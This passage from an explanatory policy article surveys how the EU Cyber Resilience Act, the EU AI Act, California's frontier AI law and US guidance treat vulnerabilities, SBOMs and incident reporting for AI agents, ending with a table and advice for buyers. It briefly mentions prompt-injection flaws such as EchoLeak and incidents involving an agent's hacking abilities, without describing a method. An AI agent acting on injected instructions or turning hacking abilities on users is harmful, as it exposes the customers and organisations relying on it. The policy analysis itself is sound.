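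These deadlines start only when there is evidence of an attack, so a flaw like EchoLeak would not trigger them. The Act defines a vulnerability to include a "susceptibility", so a particular agent's susceptibility to an injection attack that criminals have used against it would arguably qualify. An agent that customers install is a digital product under the Act, but one they use only through a website may fall outside its scope.

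From 11 December 2027, the Act will require manufacturers to draw up a machine-readable SBOM that covers at least the top-level dependencies, which is less than CISA currently recommends. Authorities will be able to request the SBOM, but manufacturers won't have to give it to customers. From the same date, manufacturers must publish information about the vulnerabilities they have fixed, including the affected product, the severity and the remedy. They may delay publication in justified cases, but they will no longer be able to present a security fix as a routine update.

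Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on those models, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers of the most capable models must also protect them against attack and report serious incidents to the authorities. Deployers receive neither the documentation nor the incident reports directly. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include separate incident reporting, don't apply yet.

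In the United States, California has required developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state since January 2026. The definition centres on catastrophic risk and physical harm. LawAI, a legal research institute, found it unclear whether existing state laws covered an incident that involved an agent's hacking abilities but caused little financial loss and no injuries. It argues that a basic reporting duty shouldn't depend on a long list of contested conditions. With such conditions, a company might have to finish much of its investigation before it knew whether it had to report.

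| Status | Measure | What it means for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Notice of exploited flaws in covered products |
| In force | AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation for developers; incident reports to authorities |
| In force | California's frontier AI law | Reports of a narrow class of incidents |
| Adopted, not yet applicable | Cyber Resilience Act, SBOM and fixed flaws | An SBOM on file; public notices after fixes |
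| Guidance | CISA's and the G7's minimum elements | Suggested fields |
| Guidance | NIST, NSA and CISA incident practices | Advice mainly for companies that train or test very capable agents |
| Proposal | SAFE | Confidential incident reports from members |

NIST's other work on agents is also non-binding. Its AI Agent Standards Initiative supports industry-led standards, open protocols and research on agents' security and identity, according to Biometric Update. Congress may give the CVE Program a firmer legal basis. *Policy Pulse* (2026) described a planned amendment in June that would place the programme inside CISA and create a 15-member board to set its priorities, though the text didn't yet name a sponsor.

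Public buyers could demand more than the law requires, because they can refuse to buy an agent that lacks a proper record. US federal policy has moved away from a uniform rule. In January 2026, the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-26-05 withdrew the requirement that software suppliers attest to secure development practices. Each agency can still choose to ask for an SBOM in its contracts. Friedman and Leiserson have written sample text for legislators who want a common requirement for AI systems, and the tender from Bonn shows that a public body can ask for such records without waiting for legislation.

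A private buyer can do the same on a smaller scale. The invoice company could ask the agent's developer to list the agent's permissions, give notice before the model changes, issue machine-readable advisories and preserve logs after an incident. A small developer that wants its business might agree, but the company that supplies the model is unlikely to unless larger customers have already insisted on the same terms.
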